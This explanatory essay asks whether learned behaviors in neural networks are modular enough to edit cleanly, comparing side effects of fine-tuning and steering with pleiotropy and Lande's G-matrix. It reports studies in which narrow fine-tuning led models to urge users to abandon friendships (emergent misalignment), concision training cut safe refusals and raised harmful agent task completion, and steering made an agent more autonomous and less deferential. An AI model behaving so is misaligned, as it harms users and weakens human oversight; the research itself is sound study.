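# Are learned behaviors in neural networks modular enough to edit without side effects?

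## What it means to edit a behavior and what counts as a side effect

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training so that the network can do something useful, such as recognize faces or write text. People often want to change one behavior of a trained network. They may want a chatbot to give shorter answers or stop repeating an outdated fact. Other behaviors then tend to change as well. How often this happens depends on how modular the behaviors are, meaning the degree to which one can change without affecting the others.

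Biologists face the same problem in genetics, where a single mutation can alter several traits of an organism. They call this effect pleiotropy, and they have theory and measures for how traits are linked and why evolution might make them more independent. Some of that work also applies to neural networks.

### Weights, activations and training

A network's adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have billions of them. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The units' outputs are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same.

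Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Write θ for the list of all weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so each step goes the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. Each step can change every weight in the network, and the rule does not separate the weights used for one ability from those used for another.

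Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a huge amount of text. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next piece a low probability. Post-training then uses examples of good answers, or rewards for them, to shape tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or reasoning at length before answering.

### Four kinds of edit

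An edit is a change to a trained network's weights or activations that is meant to change one behavior. Researchers edit networks in four main ways.

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on a small set of new examples. The researcher chooses the examples, and the gradient determines which weights change. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs whose answers explain science like a playful rubber duck.

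A direct weight edit changes a few chosen weights by a calculated amount, usually to replace one fact with another. The best-known method, ROME, changes a single weight matrix in one layer.

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the network runs. In the version that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used, the activations h at one layer become

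h′ = h + α n̄ v

where v is a direction of length one that stands for the behavior, α is the strength of the push, and n̄ is a scaling factor that makes strengths comparable across layers. To find v, they took the average activations on prompts that bring the behavior out and subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it. A negative α weakens the behavior.

Ablation switches off chosen units, or replaces their activity with something uninformative, to see which abilities suffer. Researchers use it mostly for diagnosis. Its counterpart in genetics is the knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene and see what goes wrong. Jaeger and Monk (2021), in *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, cite a fruit fly screen that sorted genes by the kind of defect their mutation caused in the embryo's segments. They point out that the method identifies necessary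 parts but, except in simple cases, does not explain how those parts work together.

Prompting also changes a model's behavior, but it is not an edit in this sense because it changes the input, not the network. Experiments with prompts are still useful here because they show which behaviors change together in a given model.

### Behaviors, side effects and the choice of what to measure

A behavior is a tendency of a network that someone can score on a fixed set of inputs. Hahm and colleagues asked a model ten questions ten times each and had a second model judge what percentage of the 100 answers showed the behavior. Ong and colleagues had a judge model rate each answer from 1 to 4 and used the same 96 prompts throughout. Because the inputs are fixed, a change in score beyond sampling noise comes from the edit. If B_j is the score for behavior j, the intended effect of an edit aimed at behavior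 i is ΔB_i, and a change ΔB_j in any other behavior is a side effect, whether it is an improvement or a loss.

Under this definition, what counts as a side effect depends on the list of behaviors. Geneticists have the same difficulty. *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes it as "a phenotype unmeasured is a phenotype uncounted".

Making a model more concise is one example of editing a behavior. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shortening the long reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes out before it answers. Some of the results, in percent, were as follows.

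| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmful agent tasks completed (AgentHarm, lower is safer) | Accuracy across 29 languages (MMLU-ProX) | Unanswerable questions recognized (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1, which trains the model to reason briefly | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
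| A "Be concise." prompt | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |

The first two columns show that L1 training clearly reduced safety, but a developer who checked only the last two would conclude that it had improved the model. TokenSkip had nearly the opposite effect, with little change in safety but a drop of more than five points on the multilingual test. So side effects depend on the particular edit as well as on the behavior it targets.

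The "Be concise." prompt made the model worse on one safety test, HarmBench, and better on the other, AgentHarm. Someone who treated safety as a single behavior and averaged the two scores would have seen a change of about one point and missed the loss on HarmBench. The gain on AgentHarm is smaller than that loss and may be noise, since it is equivalent to only about six of the test's 176 tasks.

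The apparent side effects of concision depend on what is measured. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) reports that concise prompts raised conciseness scores by 12.37 points and lowered correctness by only 1.7. But in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare concise answers with neutral ones, and it rated the concise answer more expert only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2%. Brevity can also reduce accuracy when the question contains a falsehood. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found that instructions to be brief significantly affected resistance to misinformation in 11 of 17 models, with drops of up to 20%. They suggest that rejecting a false claim takes some room for explanation. If so, this is mediated pleiotropy, in which a change to one trait (here, length)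 causes a change in another.

Average accuracy can hide both losses and gains on particular kinds of problems. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, cut the length of answers by almost half with negligible loss overall, yet GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, did 27.69% worse on the math problems. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that brevity raised large models' accuracy by 26 points. That figure covers only 115 of 1,485 problems, which Hakim chose because large models did worse on them than small ones, so there was much room for improvement and relatively little for decline. On the reading-comprehension problems in that group, brevity did not narrow the gap with small models.

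Researchers can also divide behaviors too finely. The twelve styles that Cho and colleagues measured include "concise", "efficient" and "detailed". If a concise answer scores low on detail, that is hardly a side effect, because the two scores mostly measure the same thing in opposite directions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a less obvious case. The experiment used steering directions for five supposed traits of an AI agent, including persistence and autonomy, and all five mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential. The direction for persistence moved the measure of persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and the measure of autonomy by 1.29. By these measures there was one main trait, a general readiness to act. A finer measure, the type of tool call, still showed some differences between the directions: 48%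 of the agent's calls ran code under the autonomy direction, and 88% were web searches under the tool-use direction.

Like behaviors in neural networks, biological traits have no natural unit. Height is a standard trait in human genetics, but *Populations, Traits, and Their Spatial Structure in Humans* points out that it can be divided into components such as femur length and growth hormone production. Any claim that an edit has no side effects therefore needs a list of the behaviors tested.

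That list should include behaviors the model does not currently show. Before the rubber-duck training, Hahm and colleagues had trained the same models on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. Training on the documents alone left the second behavior at 0%. After fine-tuning on only duck-style explanations, the models began urging users to give up their friendships. Models that had not been trained on the documents did not do this after the same fine-tuning. Across three such characters and two models, the behavior left out of the fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of answers.

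### The parallel with genetics

The comparison between learning and evolution goes back at least to Alan Turing in 1950, as *Learning by Population Genetics and Matrix Riccati Equation* notes. For editing, the terms of the comparison correspond as follows.

| Organism | Network |
|---|---|
| Genotype, the organism's genetic makeup | Parameters |
| Development, which turns a genotype into an organism | Architecture, the fixed layout that turns parameters into outputs |
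| Trait | Behavior |
| Fitness, which selection raises | Loss, which training lowers |

The most useful part of the analogy with genetics is the step from genotype to trait, which corresponds to the step from parameters to behavior. In both cases a small change can have many effects, and one can study those effects without asking where the change came from. Editing weights directly resembles gene editing, and fine-tuning resembles breeding for one trait and finding that others have changed with it. Steering fits less well because it leaves the parameters unchanged, much as giving an animal a hormone leaves its genes unchanged.

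The parallel with biology is loose in other ways too. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, a condition that *Natural Induction* contrasts with a ball rolling downhill. Gradient descent usually works on one network at a time. Many of biologists' measurement tools describe variation among individuals, which a single network lacks until a researcher creates it.

Mutations are also random with respect to what the organism needs, whereas a gradient step is a calculated change to all the weights at once. However, *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* proves that randomly mutating a network's weights and then applying selection amounts to a noisy form of gradient descent. The match is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero, so it may not hold for deliberate edits, which can be large.

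The last row of the table is the most disputed. Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues treat fitness as the equivalent of a loss function, while *Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding* argues that evolution computes no fitness and optimizes no loss. This dispute matters much more for explaining why modules arise than for measuring what an edit does to a finished network.

### Three meanings of "module"

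Biologists use "module" in several senses, and three of them matter for editing. A structural module is a group of units that connect more strongly to one another than to other units. A functional module is a group of units that is needed for one set of tasks but matters little for others. A variational module is a set of traits or behaviors that change together under mutation or editing, largely independently of other traits or behaviors.

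Function, development and structure need not coincide. Winther (2001), in *Varieties of Modules*, gives the example of insect and vertebrate eyes, which do the same job and depend on similar genes during development but are built quite differently.

A small experiment shows structure without function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 units each and gave each half a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half could have specialized in its own digit, since it only needed to tell the other half whether that digit was odd or even. The researchers then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed. Their index of structural modularity was

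Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

which is 0 when everything connects to everything and approaches 0.5 as the links between the halves disappear. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible links remained, the halves showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures of specialization, it began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the links were left. This was a toy network, but it is enough to show that visible clusters in the wiring can mean very little about who does what.

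A system's functions can likewise be modular even if its variation is not. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) gives the example of organs, which do distinct jobs but are not encoded by separate parts of the genome. In one of the paper's models, an organism has two chromosomes and two traits with distinct functions, and all mutations on a given chromosome change the two traits in the same ratio. A breeder who wanted to improve the first trait without changing the second would have to combine changes on both chromosomes so that their effects on the second trait canceled, unless one chromosome happened to affect only the first trait.

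Causal tracing is a technique for finding the layers where a language model processes a particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing results do not indicate which layer is best to edit, and suggests that an edit in one layer can override information held in another.

Safe editing requires variational modularity by definition, because a side effect is a change in a behavior that the edit was meant to leave alone, and variational modules are sets of behaviors that an edit can change without much effect on the rest. Structural and functional modules are only evidence of such a separation. Ablation comes closest to a direct test because it is itself an edit, but it disables units, and a small adjustment to the same units may have quite different effects. A separation that holds under one kind of edit also may not hold under another, as the different ways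 of shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning showed.

Evidence from structure and function is still useful, partly because a direct test requires editing each behavior and rescoring all the others after each edit. For 67 behaviors, that means checking 4,422 possible side effects. Also, as Jaeger and Monk observe, knowing which traits vary independently does not explain what makes them independent.

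## Pleiotropy: how one change affects many traits

Cystic fibrosis is an example of pleiotropy. It is mainly a disease of the lungs, but the mutations that cause it also make men infertile. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, notes that pleiotropy is strictly a property of mutations. Biologists use "a gene's pleiotropy" to mean the pleiotropy of a mutation that disables the gene completely. A mutation that only alters the gene may affect fewer traits.

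### Horizontal and mediated pleiotropy

In horizontal pleiotropy, one change affects two traits through separate pathways. Zhang's example is the human gene CryAB, which has apparently unrelated functions in the eye and the heart. Mutations that shorten its protein are associated with both cataracts and heart muscle disease.

In mediated, or vertical, pleiotropy, one trait affects the other. For example, the sickle cell mutation makes hemoglobin clump when it is not carrying oxygen. The clumps bend red blood cells into a sickle shape, and the bent cells pass poorly through the smallest blood vessels, so organs run short of blood.

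For a small edit aimed at behavior i, the side effect on behavior j has a part of each kind:

ΔB_j = m ΔB_i + d

Here m is the amount behavior j changes per unit change in behavior i, regardless of what causes the change in i, and d is the edit's effect on behavior j through routes that don't go through behavior i. The first term is mediated pleiotropy and the second is horizontal pleiotropy.

An editor can in principle cancel the horizontal part by combining changes. Suppose one change to the weights raises behavior 1 by two points and behavior 2 by one point, while another raises behavior 1 by one point and lowers behavior 2 by one. If the effects add up, making both changes raises behavior 1 by three points and leaves behavior 2 unchanged. Combining changes does not cancel the mediated part, because the change in behavior 1 itself causes it. The editor has to accept it, offset it with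 a separate edit to behavior 2, or weaken the link between the two behaviors.

One way to tell the two parts apart is to change the target behavior by several methods and see which side effects occur with all of them. The three ways of shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning provide a crude version of this test. All three made safe responses on HarmBench less common, which is consistent with a mediated effect, in which shorter reasoning itself makes refusals less reliable. Multilingual accuracy rose with L1 and the "Be concise." prompt but fell with TokenSkip. Shorter reasoning alone does not easily explain changes in opposite directions, so some of this effect probably came from the particular methods. Three methods are too few to be conclusive, especially as they may not have shortened the reasoning equally.

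Whether an effect counts as mediated also depends on what counts as a trait. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues, 2020) discusses phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that affects both the nervous system and skin color. Both symptoms come from a failure to convert one amino acid into another, but neither causes the other. The paper calls this vertical pleiotropy because the traits share a cause. The narrower definition, in which one trait must act on the other, is more useful for editing. If two effects merely share a cause, an editor may still be able to change one of them by intervening after their causal paths split.

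### Does every gene affect every trait?

Theorists long assumed that every mutation affects every trait, a view known as universal pleiotropy. It goes back to a geometric model that Ronald Fisher published in 1930, in which each trait is one dimension of a space, an organism is a point, and a mutation moves the point. A move in a random direction will almost never be exactly perpendicular to any axis, so it changes every trait at least slightly. Zhang calls this a toy model, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that mutations move the point in random directions.

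The rival view is modular pleiotropy, in which genes with related functions affect groups of related traits and have little effect on the rest. Much of the evidence for it comes from mice. In *Pleiotropic Patterns of Quantitative Trait Loci for 70 Murine Skeletal Traits*, Kenney-Hunt, Wang and colleagues (2008) crossed two inbred strains and measured 70 skeletal traits in 1,040 mice. They searched for loci, stretches of the genome where inheriting one strain's version rather than the other's was associated with a difference in some trait. They found 105 loci, each affecting 1 to 30 traits. The average was seven or eight, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues give the median as six. The loci had 798 links to traits, about 11% of those possible.

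These counts could be too high for single mutations. Hermisson and McGregor (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, point out that each locus was a fairly large region and might contain several mutations that affect different traits. In that case, each mutation would affect fewer traits than the whole locus does.

They could also be much too low, because a study counts only the effects it can distinguish from chance. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map and the evolvability of complex organisms* argues that the evidence for restricted pleiotropy depends heavily on statistical choices such as the significance level. For example, suppose that every locus affects all 70 traits, that the effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and that a study detects only effects larger than 1.7 standard deviations. About 9% of the effects are that large, so the study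 would report about six traits per locus instead of 70.

This model would almost never give a count as high as 30 if all loci were equally strong, but it could if some were much stronger than others. Strong loci would then pass the threshold on more traits and have larger effects on each one. Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues (2008) found this pattern in the mouse data in *Pleiotropic scaling of gene effects and the 'cost of complexity'*, though they took the low counts to mean that most mutations affect few traits. The counts alone therefore cannot rule out universal pleiotropy, but they do suggest that a typical locus has sizable effects on a few traits and, at most, small effects on the others.

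Zhang calculates that, in a species with an effective population of a million, natural selection could act on a change of only 0.001% in a moderately important trait, which almost no measurement could detect. Even moderate effects are easy to miss. In the simulations in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, samples of 1,000 individuals were often too small to detect true pleiotropy, especially when many loci had small effects. Small effects are also hard to detect in tests of language models. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 3.2 points, so an edit could lower its scores on many such tests by two points each without a clear drop on any of them.

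In human genetics, estimates of how common pleiotropy is depend heavily on how traits are grouped. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimates from the UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data. More than half of the genome showed signs of pleiotropy when traits were sorted into broad domains, but only 5.4% was found to be pleiotropic when traits were grouped by how strongly they were correlated.

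How pleiotropic genes appear also depends on the source of the data. In a database of symptoms of inherited disorders, fewer than 6% of the genes were linked to only one broad category of symptom. In the UK Biobank data, 59.7% of the genes were linked to only one cluster of traits. The number of symptom categories linked to a gene did not correlate significantly with the number of trait clusters linked to it.

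Barbitoff and colleagues conclude that recent work supports modular pleiotropy, because most mutations have a modest number of detectable effects and the links between genes and traits form clusters. But *HOPS*, which scores the pleiotropy of human genetic variants, reports that horizontal pleiotropy is pervasive, and attributes this to the very large number of variants that influence each trait. If two traits each depend on a large share of the genome, they will have many variants in common by chance. Likewise, two behaviors that each depended on a large share of a network's weights would have many weights in common.

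### Telling the two kinds apart in yeast

Counting affected traits does not reveal whether the effects are horizontal or mediated. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues developed a way to separate the two without deciding in advance which traits are independent. They crossed yeast from an oak tree with yeast from a wine barrel and studied 374 strains of their offspring. They photographed about 800 cells from each strain and measured 167 features, such as cell size and the position of the nucleus.

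The cells within a strain are genetically identical. If larger cells in a strain also tend to have larger nuclei, something other than genetic differences must link the two traits. The researchers calculated this within-strain correlation for each pair of traits and compared it with the correlation between the traits' averages across strains. If two traits are correlated more strongly between strains than within them, genetic differences are probably creating an additional link, which is horizontal pleiotropy.

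They found both kinds. Of the 41 loci they detected, 36 affected more than one trait. The median was five of the 167 traits, although one locus affected 73. Most pairs of traits had little inherent connection: 74% had within-strain correlations below 0.2. Of the pairs with higher correlations, 75% shared at least one locus, compared with 36% of the other pairs. This is what one would expect if many loci affect several traits because the traits are already linked. But in 43% of the pairs that shared a locus, the correlation was significantly higher between strains than within them, which points to horizontal pleiotropy as well.

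The method can misclassify one kind as the other. Cell size and the width of the neck between a cell and its bud had a correlation of 0.40 between strains but only 0.15 within them, a gap that suggests horizontal pleiotropy. But the neck starts out narrow even in large cells, so mixing cells at different stages of division hid a real link between the two traits. Among cells at similar stages, the within-strain correlation was closer to the one between strains. Sorting cells by stage did not reduce the gap at all for about half of the trait pairs that had one.

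A drug that interferes with protein folding changed the correlations between traits, and higher doses changed them more. Some mutations also changed how strongly two traits were linked. A side effect measured in one version of a neural network may therefore be larger or smaller after further training.

The same comparison is possible with language models, because a model with fixed weights can give many different answers to the same prompt, much as a strain contains many different cells. If two behaviors are correlated across those answers, they were linked before anyone edited the model. If they are correlated only across differently edited copies, the edits probably created the link. As with yeast, a correlation within one model does not show which behavior affects the other, or whether both depend on a third.

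### Effects that appear only under other conditions

Another yeast experiment bears more directly on whether an edit is safe. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, studied yeast mutants that had evolved in a laboratory where glucose was scarce and fresh food arrived every 48 hours. Single mutations made the yeast grow much better there than their ancestor, which is puzzling if most mutations affect many traits. Perhaps these mutations affected only a few traits, or perhaps they affected many but only a few mattered in the conditions where the yeast evolved.

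The researchers chose 292 mutants, each identified by a DNA barcode. They mixed the mutants with the ancestral strain, let them compete for several feeding cycles, and sequenced the barcodes to see which mutants became more common. This gave a precise measure of each mutant's fitness, its growth advantage over the ancestor. They did this in 45 environments. Nine repeated the home conditions on different occasions, and another 16 changed fitness by amounts similar to the variation among those repeats. The other 20 changed it more, for example through added salt, drugs or a different feeding schedule.

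Nobody can measure every trait of a yeast cell, so Kinsler and colleagues worked backward from fitness. They modeled the fitness f of mutant i in environment j as

f_ij = p_i1 e_1j + p_i2 e_2j + … + p_ik e_kj

Here p_i1 is mutant i's effect on an unobserved trait 1, e_1j is how much that trait matters in environment j, and k is the number of traits. These traits are statistical components and need not match anything visible in a cell. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the values of p and e that explain the most variation with the fewest components.

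In the 25 environments at or near home, the researchers could distinguish eight components from noise. The first accounted for 95% of the variation in fitness. They then built models from 60 of the mutants and used these models to predict the fitness of the other 232. The table gives the share of variation that the predictions explained.

| Environment | With the five largest components | With all eight |
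|---|---|---|
| Home and similar conditions (average) | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| Fresh food every day | 60% | 73% |
| Fresh food every six days | 25% | 46% |

The three smallest components added only 1.1 percentage points near home, but 13 and 21 points under the two altered feeding schedules. They added very little in some of the other distant environments. Only a few of the mutations' effects mattered much in environments near home, but others became important in some distant ones. Kinsler and colleagues describe the mutations as locally modular and globally pleiotropic. The model had eight components throughout, but the importance of each varied with the environment. The true number of components is probably larger, since less precise measurements would have revealed fewer than eight.

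Mutants with a disabled IRA1 gene had the largest advantage in their home environment but did very badly in salty conditions. That does not prove pleiotropy, because a single trait could help in one environment and harm in another. Stronger evidence comes from mutants of two other genes, GPB2 and PDE2, which restrain the same signaling pathway. The two groups had similar fitness at home, but salt harmed the PDE2 mutants much more. If only one trait had been involved, mutants with similar fitness at home should have had similar fitness in salt too.

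Latent pleiotropy is a useful name for effects like these, which exist all along but matter only when conditions change. It differs from hidden pleiotropy, in which opposite effects cancel out in population averages. Natural selection did not remove the mutants that would do badly in salt, because they were not growing in salt. A developer who adjusts an edit until it passes a set of tests is selecting similarly. The edit may look clean only because the tests resemble the conditions in which the developer made it. For instance, tests confined to the topic of the training examples would not detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to bad behavior in unrelated areas.

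The experiment also suggests a partial remedy. The eight-component model came entirely from environments at or near home, yet it explained between 29% and 95% of the variation in fitness in the distant ones, depending on the environment. Small, precisely measured differences near home therefore helped predict large differences elsewhere. With fewer near-home environments, the minor components were harder to detect and some predictions got worse. For a language model, the equivalent would be to score an edit on many slightly different versions of the test prompts and look for small but consistent changes. Whether those changes would predict large side effects as well as they did in yeast is an open question.

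### How one parameter change reaches several behaviors

In a neural network, one change to the weights can reach several behaviors through shared computation, through superposition, or by spreading through later layers.

In shared computation, several behaviors use the same intermediate result. A chatbot might use one internal estimate of how dangerous a request is to decide both whether to refuse and whether to add a warning. Editing the weights that compute this estimate would then change both behaviors. Zhang describes a similar case in yeast, where the enzyme made by the gene HIS7 has a single chemical activity that the cell uses to make two kinds of molecule. *Protein ensembles link genotype to phenotype* reports that pleiotropy arises more often from one molecular function with several outcomes than from several separate functions, and that drugs aimed at only one outcome may fail for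 this reason.

This kind of side effect is horizontal, since neither refusals nor warnings cause the other. An editor could change only refusals by leaving the estimate alone and adjusting the later weights that turn it into a refusal. But if the shared computation is the target behavior, the effect is mediated. For example, a model that gets worse at arithmetic will also get worse at working out a household budget.

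Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, where a feature is anything the network represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of a person's name. Suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, w_1, w_2 and so on, each of length one, and that later layers read a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. Steering with strength α along w_i then changes the reading of feature j by

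α (w_i · w_j)

The product in parentheses is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. A layer with d neurons has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores n features, with n larger than d, some of them must interfere. The sum of a feature's squared products with all the others averages at least n/d − 1 across features, however training arranges the directions. For 100,000 features in a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about 23. If the interference were spread evenly, editing one feature would move each of the others by only about 1.5% as much as the target. Training could instead concentrate the interference on features that rarely occur together.

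These side effects are also horizontal, because they do not pass through the target behavior. An editor can cancel any one of them by pushing in a direction perpendicular to the feature it would affect. In this example, the editor could protect up to 4,095 features exactly, though each one may make the target harder to move. The editor cannot protect all the other features. If the features fill the space evenly, a push of a given strength causes the same total interference in every direction, so protecting the features on a test list moves the interference to features that are not on it.

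The remaining route is propagation, in which a change in one layer alters the inputs to every later layer. In a language model, the change can also alter the generated text, which becomes part of the input for the next word. Some of the resulting side effects are mediated by the target behavior, as may happen when brief answers leave false claims uncorrected. A developer could still weaken that link, perhaps by training the model to put the correction first. Other side effects are horizontal because they branch off before the target behavior appears, and a second edit in a later layer could cancel them.

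Propagation can also produce pleiotropic effects that testing misses. Many units stay at or near zero until their total input passes a threshold. A small disturbance from an edit may leave such a unit inactive on every test prompt but activate it on another prompt that already brings its input close to the threshold.

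## The G-matrix and its counterpart in a neural network

When breeders select for one trait, they need to know how much other traits will change. They can't work this out by counting the traits that each mutation affects, because selection acts on many genes at once and their effects can reinforce or cancel one another. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation that predicts these changes for any number of traits. A very similar equation applies to networks trained by gradient descent, at least for small changes.

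### Lande's equation

Lande's equation is

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the list of changes in the traits' averages from one generation to the next.

β is the selection gradient, which describes the direction and strength of selection. Its entry β_i is the amount by which relative fitness (reproductive success compared with the population's average) rises per unit of trait i when the other measured traits stay the same. If selection favors only trait 1, then β_1 is the only entry that isn't zero, even if individuals with a high trait 1 usually have a high trait 2 as well.

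G is the G-matrix, a square table of the traits' additive genetic variances and covariances. "Additive" refers to gene effects that add up and that parents pass on to their offspring predictably. The diagonal entry G_11 is the variance of trait 1. G_12 is the covariance of traits 1 and 2, which is positive if the genetic differences that raise one tend to raise the other.

For two traits, the equation becomes

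Δz_1 = G_11 β_1 + G_12 β_2

Δz_2 = G_12 β_1 + G_22 β_2

So trait 2 changes even when β_2 is zero, unless the covariance is also zero. For example, if both traits have a variance of 1 and their genetic correlation is 0.6, then G_12 is 0.6. Selecting on trait 1 alone with strength 1 then raises trait 1 by 1 and trait 2 by 0.6.

A breeder who wants trait 2 to stay the same has to select against it. In the second equation, this means 0.6 + β_2 = 0, so β_2 = −0.6. But this also slows trait 1, which now rises by only 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the correlation were 0.95, trait 1 would rise by only 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10.

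### Evolvability and conditional evolvability

Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, turned these two situations into general measures. Evolvability is the response in the direction of selection, per unit of selection strength, when other traits are free to change:

e(β) = βᵀGβ / |β|²

Conditional evolvability is the response when selection prevents change in every other direction. For a β of length one, it is

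c(β) = 1 / (βᵀG⁻¹β)

where G⁻¹ is the inverse of G. For trait i alone, this is 1 divided by the ith diagonal entry of G⁻¹. Hansen and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2003, in *Evolvability and genetic constraint in Dalechampia blossoms*. In nature the restraint comes from stabilizing selection, which penalizes departures from an optimum.

The table gives the results for two traits with unit variance. Its last column is the participation ratio, a count of effective dimensions.

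| Genetic correlation | Evolvability of trait 1 | Change in trait 2 when selection favors only trait 1 | Conditional evolvability of trait 1 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.47 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

Many weak correlations can restrict a trait as much as one strong correlation. If a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten others, and those ten are uncorrelated with one another, holding one of them fixed leaves 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 of the response, but holding all ten fixed leaves 1 − 10 × 0.3² = 0.10.

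Hansen and Houle used a 20-dimensional G-matrix for wing shape in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to estimate how easily selection could give the fly the wings of seven related species. Preventing all other changes in shape greatly reduced the response, to between 8% and 44% of its unrestricted size, depending on the species.

Adding a trait to the analysis can lower conditional evolvability but never raise it, so a short list of tests makes a behavior look easier to isolate than it is. The measure is also hard to estimate because, as Hansen and Houle point out, it depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues of G, which have the largest relative errors.

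Eigenvalues are the amounts of variation along the matrix's independent directions. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, there is a variance of 1.6 along the direction in which both traits rise together, and 0.4 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares:

(1.6 + 0.4)² / (1.6² + 0.4²) = 4 / 2.72 ≈ 1.47

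The participation ratio ranges from 1, when all variation lies along one line, to the number of traits, when variation is equal in every direction. Because it summarizes the whole matrix, it can be high even when two traits are strongly correlated. Suppose there are ten traits with unit variance, eight of them independent of all the others and two correlated with each other at 0.95. The participation ratio is about 8.5, close to the maximum of 10, but a breeder who selects on one of the correlated traits while holding the other fixed gets only about a tenth of the usual response.

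### Deriving the network version

For a network, let B be the list of behavior scores B_1 to B_n. The gradient ∇B_i is a list with one entry per weight, giving the change in score i per unit change in that weight. Put these gradients in the rows of a matrix J. A small change δ to the weights then changes the scores by

ΔB ≈ Jδ

Suppose that a developer trains the network to raise the weighted sum β_1B_1 + … + β_nB_n, where the β values say how much each behavior counts. The gradient of this sum is Jᵀβ, so a step of size η changes the weights by δ = ηJᵀβ. Substituting this into the formula for ΔB gives

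ΔB ≈ η JJᵀβ

This is Lande's equation with JJᵀ in place of G. Entry (i, j) of JJᵀ is the inner product of the gradients of behaviors i and j, which is large and positive when the same weight changes raise both. If both gradients have length one and their inner product is 0.6, training on behavior 1 alone moves behavior 2 by 0.6 times as much as it moves behavior 1. Holding behavior 2 fixed reduces the gain in behavior 1 to 0.64 of what it would otherwise be, as in the breeding example.

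A 2026 post in the series that began with *Fruit of Preterition* drew this parallel through the neural tangent kernel and proposed a matrix of gradient overlaps as a G-matrix for language models. The kernel is a table of gradient inner products for the network's outputs on pairs of inputs. It determines how far training on one input moves the output on another; *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a short derivation. Behavior scores depend on the outputs, so JJᵀ = AΘAᵀ, where Θ is the kernel and A is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the outputs.

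Conditional evolvability has a direct meaning for editing. Consider the smallest change to the weights that raises behavior i by one unit and leaves the other listed behaviors alone. Any change consists of a combination of the gradients, Jᵀa, plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them. To first order the remainder changes no score and only makes the edit longer, so the smallest edit has no remainder. The coefficients a must satisfy JJᵀa = u_i, where u_i is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Therefore

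δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹u_i

and the squared length of the edit is

|δ|² = u_iᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ JJᵀ (JJᵀ)⁻¹u_i = [(JJᵀ)⁻¹]_ii

The squared length of the edit is the ith diagonal entry of the inverse of JJᵀ, or 1 divided by the conditional evolvability. For two behaviors whose gradients have length one and an inner product of 0.6, the squared length is 1/0.64, so the edit to behavior 1 is 1.25 times as long as it would be if behavior 2 were free to change. With an inner product of 0.95, it is 3.2 times as long.

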